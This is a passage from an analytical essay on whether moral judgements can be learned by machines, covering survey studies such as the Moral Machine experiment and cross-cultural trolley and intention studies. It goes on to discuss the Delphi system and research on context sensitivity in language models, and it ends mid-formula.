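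When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% favoured saving women. When they could also answer that the car should treat men and women equally, 97.9% chose that answer. Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions, the exception being whether to save more people or fewer.

These figures can be consistent, because the forced question measures which way people lean and the other measures whether they want the car to act on that leaning. If everyone who wanted equal treatment had picked at random when forced to choose, only about 51% of all respondents would have chosen to save women. So many people who think that sex should not count apparently still lean towards women when they have to choose. A value-of-life model fitted to forced choices treats this leaning as a difference in the worth of lives.

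A car's designers can choose to treat people equally, which a driver in a two-lane simulator can't do. They can program the car to ignore sex, or not build anything that detects it. In another of Bigman and Gray's surveys, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered age, sex and status.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the first two answers contained the word "kill" and the third did not, though the third could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this problem in a further survey of 843 Americans, where the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering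 personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness and status, but 53.1% now preferred to save people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. According to Awad and colleagues, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The wording may not account for the whole drop, since Bigman and Gray also recruited the second group differently and only in the United States.

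Awad and colleagues let Moral Machine users set sliders, after 13 forced choices, to show how much each feature should matter. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common setting was the midpoint for sex and fitness, but not for age, the number of lives or obeying the law. Slider settings clearly conflicted with the earlier choices only for social status. Users had tended to save people of higher status, but they mostly set the slider for equal treatment.

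The sliders started at an estimate of each user's preferences, based on the choices they had just made. This may have pulled the answers towards those choices, although people who moved a given slider showed the same overall pattern. The main remaining disagreement is about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, but most slider users did not. Awad and colleagues leave open whether the two methods measure one stable set of preferences in different ways or show that people's preferences are fragmented and inconsistent. If preferences are inconsistent, a programmer can't find out what people "really" want by collecting more answers to either question, and somebody has to decide which question the machine should answer.

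### Adding facts to the case

Changing the facts of a case should have the clearest effect on moral judgements, but *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) offers weaker evidence for this than it claims. The researchers asked 29 students yes-or-no questions about 23 bare actions, such as "kill", and 82 actions with some context, such as "kill time". They then calculated the absolute difference in the share of yes answers between each bare action and its versions with context. These differences were significantly greater than zero (p < 0.001).

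The problem is that an absolute difference can't be negative. The test ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If context had no effect, positive and negative differences should roughly balance, but taking absolute values makes every negative difference positive. The reported result, T = 2278, is the sum of the ranks from 1 to 67 (67 × 68 / 2), the highest total that 67 differences can produce. Absolute differences always produce this total, even if each one is due to a single student's careless answer.

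People almost certainly judge killing time differently from killing. The word "time" changes which act they are judging, so the difference doesn't show that context changes their verdict on the same act. The researchers' example of having a gun "to defend myself" is more relevant, because it adds a reason to the same act, and people's opinions on it varied widely.

Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Goodness behind a wheel*, using ordinary traffic situations in which nobody's life is at stake. They varied whether the driver seemed to be a good or bad person (the agent), whether the driver obeyed the traffic rules (the deed), and whether there was a collision (the consequences). In their first study, each of 457 professional ethicists judged one combination, presented as text or as a video clip. Members of the public took part in a second study, which included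 more immersive scenes.

The driver's character had a strong and consistent effect on moral judgements in both studies. Obeying the rules and avoiding a collision had less reliable effects. This matters for anyone building a machine from simulator data, because the drivers in the Osnabrück experiments only chose between two lanes, and the experiments gave no information about their character or why they were driving.

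However, "character" is a rather broad category here. The paper's examples of a good and a bad agent are a driver who rushes an injured passenger to hospital and one who speeds while drunk. These drivers differ in their reasons for speeding and in how much danger they create, as well as in character. If the scenarios resembled these examples, the effect of "character" would combine several factors that a machine might need to separate. A self-driving car also has no character in the human sense, though Cecchini and colleagues suggest that its goals and driving style could play a similar role.

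The medium also affected judgements, but not in a consistent direction. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that text and video may suit different kinds of moral information. For example, a sentence can state that a driver is kind, whereas a video has to show it. In such cases, the medium changes which facts people consider, while their underlying standards may stay the same.

People's responses to added facts can also be regular enough to calculate. Pucci and Gagliardi describe four experiments in which participants decided whether a self-driving car should swerve into a wall, risking the driver, or continue towards five pedestrians. As the risk to the driver rose or the risk to the pedestrians fell, fewer people chose to swerve, and a linear rule described the trade-off. A model can easily include both risks. In a final experiment, however, participants chose to swerve more often if they believed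 that other drivers did so, even though this made nobody safer.

### When one scale is not enough

Agrawal and colleagues found two feature interactions, which a model has to handle differently. The first was whether a child crossing illegally was alone or with an adult. This concerns only one side of the choice, so a model can still give each side one number if it has separate entries for the two cases. In the second, the weight of crossing illegally depended on whether the other side was a person or an animal, so a model can't give the person crossing a fixed value.

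This can make a single scale of value unworkable. Suppose a clinic uses one rule to decide which of two patients to see first. If their pain scores differ by at least two points, the one in more pain goes first. Otherwise, the one who arrived earlier does.

| Patient | Arrived | Pain score |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | 9:00 | 5 |
| Ben | 9:10 | 6 |
| Carla | 9:20 | 7 |

Asha goes before Ben because their pain scores are close and she arrived earlier. Ben goes before Carla for the same reason. But Carla goes before Asha because Carla's pain is two points worse. No single scale can give all three rankings, since it would need v(Asha) > v(Ben) > v(Carla) > v(Asha). Whatever numbers a programmer chooses, at least one pair will be ranked wrongly, and more data won't help. Arrival time has no fixed weight because it counts only when the pain scores are close.

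The rule can be written in one line of code, so a machine can handle this kind of context-dependence even though a value-of-life model can't. The rule doesn't determine whom to see first if all three are waiting, but the staff would face that problem as much as a computer would. The interactions in the Moral Machine data don't show that people's moral preferences are often cyclic like this.

### What a fitted model can absorb

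With enough data, a flexible model can learn the effect of any feature that varies in the data and is included in its inputs. It can also learn how these features interact, including orderly trade-offs like the one between risk to the driver and risk to pedestrians. Some changes of setting need no correction because they affect every option equally. If the inputs included the medium, a model could also learn that people push more often in virtual reality than when they read the dilemma. But its designers could not determine from the data whether to follow the readers or the people who pushed.

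A model cannot learn the effect of a factor that never varies in its data. Suppose a model adds w·x to the score for breaking a traffic rule, where x is 1 if the driver is rushing someone to hospital and 0 otherwise. If no driver in the data is on the way to hospital, x is always 0, so w·x is 0 whether w is 0 or 50. Both values fit the data equally well, but they lead to opposite advice about the first driver with an injured passenger. More trials of the same kind would not help. Neither would a neural network, because its answer would depend on how it happens to generalise, not on evidence about hospital trips.

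Leaving out possible answers causes the same difficulty. If a model's training data contain only choices between two victims, the data don't show whether people would have preferred to disregard the difference between the victims. The model's designers can add that option, but they can only learn how often people want it by asking them.

In principle, a machine could detect that a case is unlike those it was trained on and refer it to a person. It can do this when a familiar input takes an unfamiliar value, such as nine pedestrians when its training cases had no more than six. Detection is much harder when the relevant fact isn't an input at all. The Osnabrück model would treat the drunk driver and the driver with the injured passenger identically, and its output would not show that a relevant fact was missing.

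## How far moral judgements vary between societies

Apart from the users of the Moral Machine, most of the people whose verdicts the previous sections describe lived in Germany, Britain or the United States. A model fitted to their answers can't learn how people judge in Jakarta or in a Fijian village, because its data contain no judgements from those places. How much this matters depends on how far, and why, moral judgements differ between societies.

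### Why two communities might disagree

Suppose people in two towns disagree about whether a baker may throw away unsold bread. People in both towns may care about the hungry and about the baker's freedom to run her business, but weigh these concerns differently. Or people in one town may regard bread as sacred, an idea that would not occur to anyone in the other. Or people in both towns may share the same moral standards but disagree about the facts, because those in one town believe day-old bread makes people ill.

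A simple model gives an act the following score in community c:

X = w₁(c)·x₁ + w₂(c)·x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the case, and each w(c) is the weight that the community gives it. If the towns differ only in how they weigh hunger and freedom, a programmer can keep the features and adjust the weights. But no adjustment will capture the sacredness of bread unless the model has a feature for it. The programmer could use one long list of features for every community and set the weight to zero for any feature a community doesn't care about, but somebody would first have to find out what belongs on the list.

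Different beliefs can easily look like different weights. Suppose both towns would subtract 10 points from the score for handing out old bread if it were certain to make someone ill, and proportionally fewer if it were only a risk. If one town puts the risk at 2%, it subtracts 0.2 points, and if the other puts it at 30%, it subtracts 3. A model whose only information about the bread is that it is old can match both towns by giving that fact a different weight for each. But if a doctor convinced the more worried town that the risk is really 2%, people there would subtract only 0.2 points, while the model would still subtract 3.

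### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions made on a website by visitors from 233 countries and territories. The site opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. In each session, a visitor saw 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes had failed, and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The question was what the car *should* do, so the answers are closer to moral judgements than a driver's choices would be.

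Each side had one to five characters from a set of 20, including a baby, a doctor, a homeless person and a cat. Twelve of the dilemmas tested six factors, with two dilemmas for each:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- younger people or older
- women or men
- fitter people or less fit
- higher social status or lower (in the main analysis, executives or homeless people)

The thirteenth dilemma used a random mix of characters. Three other factors varied at random in every dilemma: which group the car would spare by staying on course, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas.

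The researchers measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For example, the probability of sparing a group was 0.49 higher if it was the younger one. Visitors always spared exactly one group, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Visitors must therefore have spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. The preference for staying on course was only 0.06, or 53% against 47%. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and younger people over older.

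These effect sizes depend partly on which dilemmas people saw. The main results cover only dilemmas in which the two groups differed in the feature at issue, such as women on one side and men on the other. Awad and colleagues expect that including just as many dilemmas with, say, men on both sides would halve the effect of sex and increase the effect of crossing legally. A programmer therefore could not assume that the effect of 0.49 for sparing the young would hold in another setting. Bigman and Gray also criticised the study for giving visitors no way to say that the car should treat both groups equally.

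The visitors chose to take part, and about 70% of them were men. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. To check how much this mattered, the researchers reweighted the answers of American visitors to match census data on age, sex, income and education. Only the preference for sparing pedestrians changed much. This is reassuring, but reweighting works only if, for example, the older women who visited the site judge like those who didn't, and the check covered only one country.

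Sample sizes also ranged from 101 to 448,125 people across the 130 countries compared, each of which had at least 100 respondents. If each of the 101 people in the smallest sample completed one session, together they made about 200 choices about age, and the standard error of their country's age effect is at least 0.06. A country with a sample this small and a measured effect of 0.49 could easily have a true effect of 0.40.

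### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues gave each country nine scores and used an algorithm to group countries with similar scores into three clusters. The "Western" cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the "Eastern" cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the "Southern" cluster consists of Latin America, France and places with French influence. The clusters roughly match an existing map of cultures. They also appeared among people who used the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so differences in translation probably don't explain them.

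The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had unusually strong preferences for women and for fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. The preferences for people who cross legally and for pedestrians over passengers were about the same in all three clusters.

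The scores used to cluster countries measure how many standard deviations each country is from the average country, so a country with a negative score for sparing the young may still prefer to spare them. For example, if the age effect averaged 0.45 across countries with a standard deviation of 0.1, a country with an effect of 0.30 would score −1.5, but its users would still have spared the younger group 65% of the time. Standardising also gives factors on which countries differ slightly the same influence as factors on which they differ widely. A few percentage points can therefore separate two countries sharply if most countries are close together on that factor.

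The published results show changes in strength more fully than changes in direction. Women were favoured over men in "nearly all" countries, so there were a few exceptions. Reversing the age effect would take a very large shift, but the tiny preference for staying on course could easily disappear or reverse in some countries. The researchers could check direction more fully for groups of people than for countries, using the answers 492,921 visitors gave about themselves. When they compared men with women, rich with poor, and religious people with others, both groups leaned the same way on all nine factors.

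Differences between countries followed a pattern:

| Preference for sparing | Stronger in countries with |
|---|---|
| More lives | A more individualistic culture |
| Younger people | A more individualistic culture |
| People crossing legally | Higher income per person and stronger rule of law |
| People of higher status | More economic inequality |
| Women | Better health and survival for women relative to men |

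People in countries culturally further from the United States tended to answer the dilemmas less like Americans (a rank correlation of 0.49). Random noise or careless clicking would not produce this correlation, so it makes the data more credible. But it can't show why countries differ, and some possible explanations don't involve differences in how people weigh moral considerations.

Awad and colleagues suggest that people in countries with weak institutions are more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally because they see more rule-breaking go unpunished. If so, their tolerance may partly reflect a factual belief. In a city where the signals are often broken and everyone ignores them, crossing on red is weak evidence that a pedestrian is reckless. Two people who equally dislike recklessness would then judge the same pedestrian differently if only one of them lived in such a city, and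 a fitted model would record this as a difference in how much they respect the law.

The study was also limited to nine factors, so it could show that countries weigh those factors differently, but not that people in one country care about a factor it left out.

### The trolley problem in 42 countries

The same website offered the switch, loop and footbridge cases. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analyses the answers of 70,000 people who completed all three between June 2017 and March 2019. It includes only countries with at least 200 such people.

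On average across countries, 81% of respondents thought the man should flip the switch, 72% thought so when the side track looped back towards the five, and 51% thought he should push the large person off the footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Many Labs 2, a smaller project in 19 countries, had already found the same tendency, although in two of its countries approval was slightly higher for the loop case than for the switch case, which could be due to chance.

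Societies can rank the three cases in the same order and still reach opposite verdicts on some of them. In a logistic model, the three averages correspond to scores of 1.45, 0.94 and 0.04, so using a person's body to stop the trolley lowers the score by about 0.5, and having to push him lowers it by another 0.9. If people in a hypothetical country applied the same penalties but were more reluctant to sacrifice anyone, so that each score was 1 point lower, the order would stay the same, but less than half of them would approve of the sacrifice in the second and third cases.

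| Case | Average of 42 countries | Imagined country |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 81% | 61% |
| Loop | 72% | 49% |
| Footbridge | 51% | 28% |

The order is the same in both countries, but in the second, unlike the first, there is no clear majority for acting in the loop case and most people reject the push. A machine given only the universal order could not predict what most people in either country think the man should do.

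The drops in approval between the trolley cases probably differ between countries too. Among countries with large samples, the drop from switch to loop was fairly similar, but the drop from loop to footbridge varied widely. Awad and colleagues take this to mean that culture strongly affects judgements about the footbridge case.

They also found that people approved of sacrifice more often in countries with high relational mobility, where it is easy to make new friends and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, the correlation was 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. Other research had found that people who endorse sacrifice seem less trustworthy. That impression might do more harm in a place like Japan, where, as *Culture and Unmerited Authorship Credit* explains, someone who has offended a colleague can't easily find another. If fear of seeming untrustworthy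 only stops people from *saying* that the man should push, people's judgements may differ less between countries than their answers do, though the researchers think this fear could also change what people believe.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the correlations suggest. Most of the effect came from Asian countries, and the reported p-values imply that the data covered only six of them. Researchers had also tested only Western societies for the link between endorsing sacrifice and seeming untrustworthy.

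The sample is also a problem, because of the roughly 20,000 people who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. This may help explain why half of them would have the man pushed, when only 11% of visitors to the Moral Sense Test website had approved of Frank's push some 15 years earlier. Awad and colleagues cite data showing that approval has risen, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. The two websites also asked different questions. The two groups of volunteers differed by about 40 percentage points even though most people in the earlier group were American and the United States was among the most accepting countries in the later one. A difference between two countries in a survey like this could therefore partly reflect who took part in each.

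Other studies also find that societies rank the dilemmas in the same order but differ in how strongly they approve of the sacrifice. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review, describes a project by Bago and colleagues that many laboratories carried out in 45 countries on every inhabited continent. In all 45, people were more willing to sacrifice one person in the switch case than in the footbridge case. A more recent paper, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025), summarises earlier findings similarly and adds that approval was lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones. It objects that Awad and colleagues had no evidence for attributing the shared order to basic cognitive processes. That seems right, since a norm against assault found in every country could produce the same order.

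Small communities do not all differ from Western samples in the same direction. According to the review, indigenous people in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to favour sacrifice for the greater good. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifice among people who live by small-scale farming in Nicaragua.

### Accidents and excuses in ten societies

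Trolley studies describe people who act deliberately, but in ordinary life it often matters more whether somebody meant to do harm at all. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested how much intent affects moral judgements among 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small traditional societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community.

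Participants heard stories about someone who hit another person, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the act was intentional, and in others it was an accident, such as when the character mistook the bag for their own. Other versions left the intention open but gave the character a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Participants rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether the character deserved punishment and what others would think of the character.

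Overall, an intention or a motive multiplied the odds of a harsher verdict by about 5. For example, if half of the participants condemned an accident to at least a certain degree, about 83% would condemn the deliberate act at least that much. The factor was about 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the food taboo.

The effect also varied between societies. It was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and not statistically significant among the Himba of Namibia or in Yasawa, in the Pacific. If societies vary around the average as the fitted model assumes, the factor would lie between roughly 3 and 8 in two thirds of them. The effect varied most for theft, where intentions mattered greatly to verdicts in Los Angeles but little or not at all among the Hadza, the Himba and people in Yasawa.

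The study shows convincingly that societies differ in how much weight they give intentions, but a non-significant effect doesn't establish that a society gives them none. About 32 people took part in each society, and each heard only one of four versions of the theft story, so only about eight people per society judged the deliberate theft and about eight the accidental one.

A second set of stories concerned excuses for hitting someone. In virtually all the societies, participants strongly excused a person who was defending himself or who needed to reach a bucket to put out a fire. This included Yasawa, so people there considered the reasons for an act even though they hardly distinguished deliberate harm from accidents. Insanity and the mistaken belief that a playful scuffle was a real fight were strong excuses in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but no excuse in Yasawa. No society excused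 a man who hit a weak person in the sincere belief that it was praiseworthy to toughen him up.

A machine could represent much of this with weights, but it would need separate ones for each society and type of wrong. Societies may also share a way of judging but apply it to different wrongs. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that people everywhere judge some acts only by what happened. In Los Angeles, for instance, a driver who didn't notice the speed limit still gets a fine. People elsewhere may judge more wrongs this way.

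A harsh reaction to an accident can also express something other than blame. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They expect catastrophe to follow even if the couple did not know that they were related, and they hold the whole community responsible for repairing the damage. Astuti and Bloch found that people understood the difference between deliberate and unwitting incest, but considered blame separately from the consequences, which troubled them more. An experiment that combined both concerns in one score for "badness" might suggest that these people give little weight to intentions, when they actually differ from other societies in what they believe incest causes.

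### Behaviour that people praise everywhere

The evidence for shared moral values comes largely from older descriptions of how people live. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, start from the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predict that people in every society will approve of seven kinds of behaviour:

- helping kin
- helping one's group
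- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources
- respecting prior possession

They tested the prediction on anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies. *Trust and Cooperation* reports that the accounts almost always mentioned these kinds of behaviour, and always as something good. Curry summarises the finding in Quartz's *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity* as "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code".

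That goes further than the evidence. Approval of each behaviour shows that it has positive weight, but not how much, and moral disagreements are often about what to do when two good things conflict. A mayor who gives a council job to her nephew helps her kin but does not divide a scarce resource fairly. Two societies that praise both kin loyalty and fair division could still reach opposite judgements about her. Particularists would add that people may admire courage without thinking that a burglar's courage makes the burglary any better.

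The studies that Curry and colleagues list in support of their theory show how a shared value can vary in strength. In one analysis, loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 societies (93%), but loyalty to the wider society reached that level in only 60 of 84 (71%). Another study, of six countries including India and Italy, found general agreement on how serious various antisocial acts are and how much official punishment they deserve.

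### Considerations that are missing from the list

Purity, such as avoiding forbidden food, does not obviously fit any of Curry's seven kinds of behaviour. According to *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (2025), people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies tend to endorse moral codes based on individual rights, while people elsewhere emphasise communal duties and spiritual purity more. In Confucian ethics, a person's duties depend on how close they are to others and on everyone's status.

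Some of these differences are probably in how much weight people give to the same considerations. *Culture and Unmerited Authorship Credit* reports evidence that relationships count for more in collectivist cultures. In one example it gives, researchers asked people in India and the United States about a man who is taking a ring to his friend's wedding but has lost his train ticket. He can either steal a ticket from a rich man or fail to deliver the ring. People in both countries can see that stealing is wrong and that the friend is counting on him, so a model could represent any disagreement by adjusting two weights. Purity may be different, because someone who sees nothing wrong with eating forbidden food in private, provided nobody is harmed, may have no corresponding consideration to give more weight to.

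Researchers who leave out a moral consideration may mistake disagreement for incompetence. Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development puts reasoning from abstract principles at the highest stage. Studies found that people in collectivist cultures appealed to conventions more often, and Kohlberg thought their way of life held back their moral development. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* describes another interpretation, that the scale was Western and these people's morality was equally sophisticated but based on different principles. A developer who tested a machine against a fixed list of morally relevant features could make the same mistake.

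### Disagreement within a society

Comparing national averages can make each country look more united than it is. Across the 42 countries in the trolley study, approval in the footbridge case averaged 51%. A yes-or-no answer with that approval rate has a variance of 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.25. If countries' approval rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which would be a large spread, the variance between countries would be 0.15², or 0.0225, only 9% of the total. The rest would be disagreement among people in the same country.

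Barrett and colleagues report that the harshness of moral judgements varied both between societies and between individuals within them. In the stories about intentions, overall harshness varied somewhat more between societies (a variance of 1.05 on the model's scale) than between individuals (0.81). In the stories about excuses, it varied far more between individuals (1.60) than between societies (0.37). These figures describe how harsh people were in general, not how much weight they gave to intentions. In the best-fitting model, that weight can differ between societies but not between individuals.

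In the Moral Machine data, about a quarter of choices between younger and older people went against the majority. Demographic differences explain little of this, since none of the six characteristics measured, which included sex, income and religiosity, had an effect as large as 0.1 on any preference. A machine given a user's country, age, sex and politics would therefore still predict that person's views poorly.

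### Universal principles or local norms

Universalists can point to much agreement between societies. People in 42 countries ranked three trolley cases in the same order, self-defence was an excuse in virtually every society where Barrett and colleagues asked about it, and anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies described the same kinds of cooperation as good. Defenders of moral grammar would expect roughly this if all humans have the same moral faculty and local experience only adjusts it.

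Universalists can also explain some variation by shared rules. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* tested whether people condemn a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities approve of it. The researchers found substantial evidence that adults in five small-scale societies and two large ones do. If everyone partly follows the rule "an act is less bad where the authorities allow it", two villages whose chiefs allow different things will reach different verdicts even though they share the rule.

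The results on theft and poisoning are the hardest to explain on this view. An adjustable moral faculty is compatible with almost any weights, but one would hardly expect the difference between stealing a bag and picking it up by mistake to matter greatly in Los Angeles and little or not at all to the Hadza. If universalists reply that intentions matter everywhere to some extent in some cases, their theory becomes harder to refute but less useful to a programmer.

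Variationists can instead see moral judgement as mainly a product of local norms. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the strong Western emphasis on intentions may have developed only within the last few thousand years, perhaps because large societies need outsiders with explicit standards of evidence to settle disputes. This would explain why the two Western communities in their study gave intentions the most weight. The variationist view also fits the large differences between societies in the footbridge case, and the correlation of Moral Machine preferences with inequality and the rule of law.

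But if norms could develop in any direction, it would be surprising that no country in the trolley study preferred pushing the man to flipping the switch. A variationist might answer that people who use a moral dilemma website are similar wherever they live, since most are young, educated and online. That is a fair objection to both Moral Machine studies, but it doesn't apply to the excuses of self-defence and necessity, which researchers also found among hunter-gatherers and herders.

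Most of the variation that researchers have measured so far looks like a difference in how much weight societies give to the same considerations, which would help anyone building an adjustable machine. However, this is partly because most of their experiments varied a list of considerations chosen in advance, and such experiments can hardly reveal any other kind of difference. Anthropologists learned of the Malagasy beliefs about incest by studying how people there reason about wrongdoing, and a developer who wants to know which inputs are missing would probably have to start the same way.

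## Whether language models respond to context as people do

A developer who uses a language model does not have to list the morally relevant inputs in advance, because anything that someone can put into words can affect the model's output. If the model learns from enough human judgements, perhaps nobody has to write the rules down either. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give two arguments for this approach. One is that machines handle general rules badly when the rules conflict. Someone who lies to protect a loved one's feelings breaks the rule against lying but respects the rule against hurting loved ones, and neither rule determines which should give way. A large collection of examples can show which one people usually put first. The other argument is that anyone who writes moral rules builds in their own values,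 while researchers who collect many people's judgements of familiar situations have less need to. (Less, but not none, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody still has to choose the situations and the people who judge them.)

In 1951, John Rawls proposed that a philosopher could present many people with a variety of cases and look for patterns in their verdicts. He never tried it, and for decades nobody could have done it on a large scale.

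### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi on a public website. Visitors typed in a situation and received a short verdict, such as "it's rude". The developers had taken an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on common-sense questions and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Most of the people who supplied these judgements were educated white Americans.

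Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, give many examples in which added context changed the verdict. Killing a bear was wrong, killing it to save a child was okay, and killing it to please a child was wrong again. Mowing the lawn late at night was rude, but okay for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere. The verdicts on phone calls even included a feature interaction:

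| | During working hours | Outside working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a friend's call | Okay | Rude |
| Ignoring the boss's call | Wrong | Okay |

Working hours excuse ignoring a friend but make it worse to ignore a boss, and nobody had to write a rule for this difference. No fixed weight for working hours can produce all four verdicts, which cover ignoring a friend or a boss, during or outside those hours.

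The developers chose these examples, and outsiders soon found worse verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* lists verdicts on spending money on Christmas presents for one's own children. Spending $15 was reasonable, $15,000 and even $15 million were okay, and $15 billion was wasteful. Visitors also obtained racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* says the developers also reported trouble with illegal acts. For instance, being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, but many people would make an exception for an emergency. Delphi had no written clauses that a programmer could check to find the cause of a bad verdict.

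### How much the examples taught it

Delphi's verdicts matched human ones on 92.8% of the judgements that its developers had held back from training. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, matched 60.2%, and its successor GPT-4 matched 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training alone does not enable a model to predict moral judgements fully. However, the comparison favours Delphi, because only Delphi had trained on this collection, with its particular phrasing and labels. GPT-3's accuracy rose to 82.8% when the researchers put some examples in its prompt, so much of the gap seems to have come from unfamiliarity with the task.

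In an experiment that varied the number of training examples, Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of them, fewer than 2,000, and 93.2% with all of them. A thousand times as many examples therefore roughly halved the error rate, from 13.1% to 6.8%. The variety of the examples could matter more than their number. A training set that mixed bare actions such as "speaking" with fuller ones such as "speaking loudly in a library" gave 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for a set of bare actions that was seven times larger.

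So a system may need surprisingly few examples to match most everyday verdicts, and it learns more from examples that include context. These results are much weaker evidence about new kinds of cases, such as the widow and her late husband's email, because the test items came from the same collection as the training items.

### An audit of the training data

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, found that all the datasets used to train Delphi drew at least some of their situations from Reddit. Three relied wholly or largely on a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, supplied the judgements.

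Many of Delphi's verdicts are not clearly moral. Its answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sound medical advice. It also output "you shouldn't" for both a Mormon and a pregnant woman drinking coffee, although the first case concerns a religious rule and the second a health risk. Giving the same answer in both cases does not show that Delphi has learned the reason for either.

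The descriptions also leave out most of the context. A judge who reads "stealing money if you are bored" has to imagine who is stealing, from whom and how much. Two judges who imagine different thefts may disagree even if they share the same standards, and the training data record only their verdicts. Talat and colleagues cite the Plymouth footbridge experiment as evidence that missing context can matter. They also doubt that anyone could describe a representative sample of moral situations.

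Even perfect training would have a limited result. If s is a description and j a person's judgement of it, training adjusts the model to make

−Σ log p(j | s)

as small as possible, where the sum runs over all the examples. A model that does this ideally gives each judgement the probability that it would have in a poll of the people who supplied the data, at the time when they supplied it. If 70 out of 100 of them think that a man may skip his cousin's wedding to watch a football final, the ideal probability of "it's okay" is 0.7. A website that prints only the likeliest verdict hides the other 30.

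Talat and colleagues also reject the developers' description of Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics. In their view, a system that outputs "it's wrong" is prescriptive, whatever its makers intended. I think this is true of the website but not of every use of such a model. A pollster who reports that 70% of respondents would excuse the man is not telling anyone to skip a wedding, and a model could present its estimate in the same way. Better accuracy would not answer their other objection, that averaging suits questions with one checkable answer, such as the weight of an ox, whereas moral views develop through argument.

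By 2025, Jiang and colleagues were describing Delphi, the best-known attempt to learn morality from examples, as a system that predicts the judgements of American participants. They acknowledged that it had pervasive biases and limited cultural awareness. They now recommend combining judgements learned from examples with principles imposed from above, at least to correct what the examples taught. Rawls also came to combine the two, arguing that moral theory has to work from both ends.

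### One added consideration at a time

Later language models learn from far more text than Delphi did, and their developers then train them to behave as assistants. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested how 22 of these models respond to added context. The oldest was Meta's Llama 2, and the newest included OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Others came from Mistral and Alibaba. The researchers ran the tests in November 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

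They started with 302 short dilemmas, each of which offers one option that breaks a common moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not break your promises", and one that does not. A language model wrote up to three variations of each, and the researchers checked them. There were 269 consequentialist variations, 138 emotional ones and 178 relational ones. One dilemma runs as follows:

| Version | What the reader learns |
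|---|---|
| Base | A gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them |
| Consequentialist | Killing him could also prevent innocent deaths and further crimes |
| Emotional | A recording carries the hostages' terrified screams |
| Relational | The hostages are your own family |

These variations correspond roughly to different kinds of context-dependence. Making the hostages relatives changes the relationship between the people involved. Adding the screams mostly changes the presentation, since anyone would assume that hostages are frightened. The consequentialist version is a mixture, because Sauter and Schirmer meant it only to make existing benefits explicit, but a reader of the base version might not have thought of further crimes.

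They measured the effect of a variation v on a dilemma x with the contextual preference shift:

CPS(x) = p(a* | v(x)) − p(a* | x)

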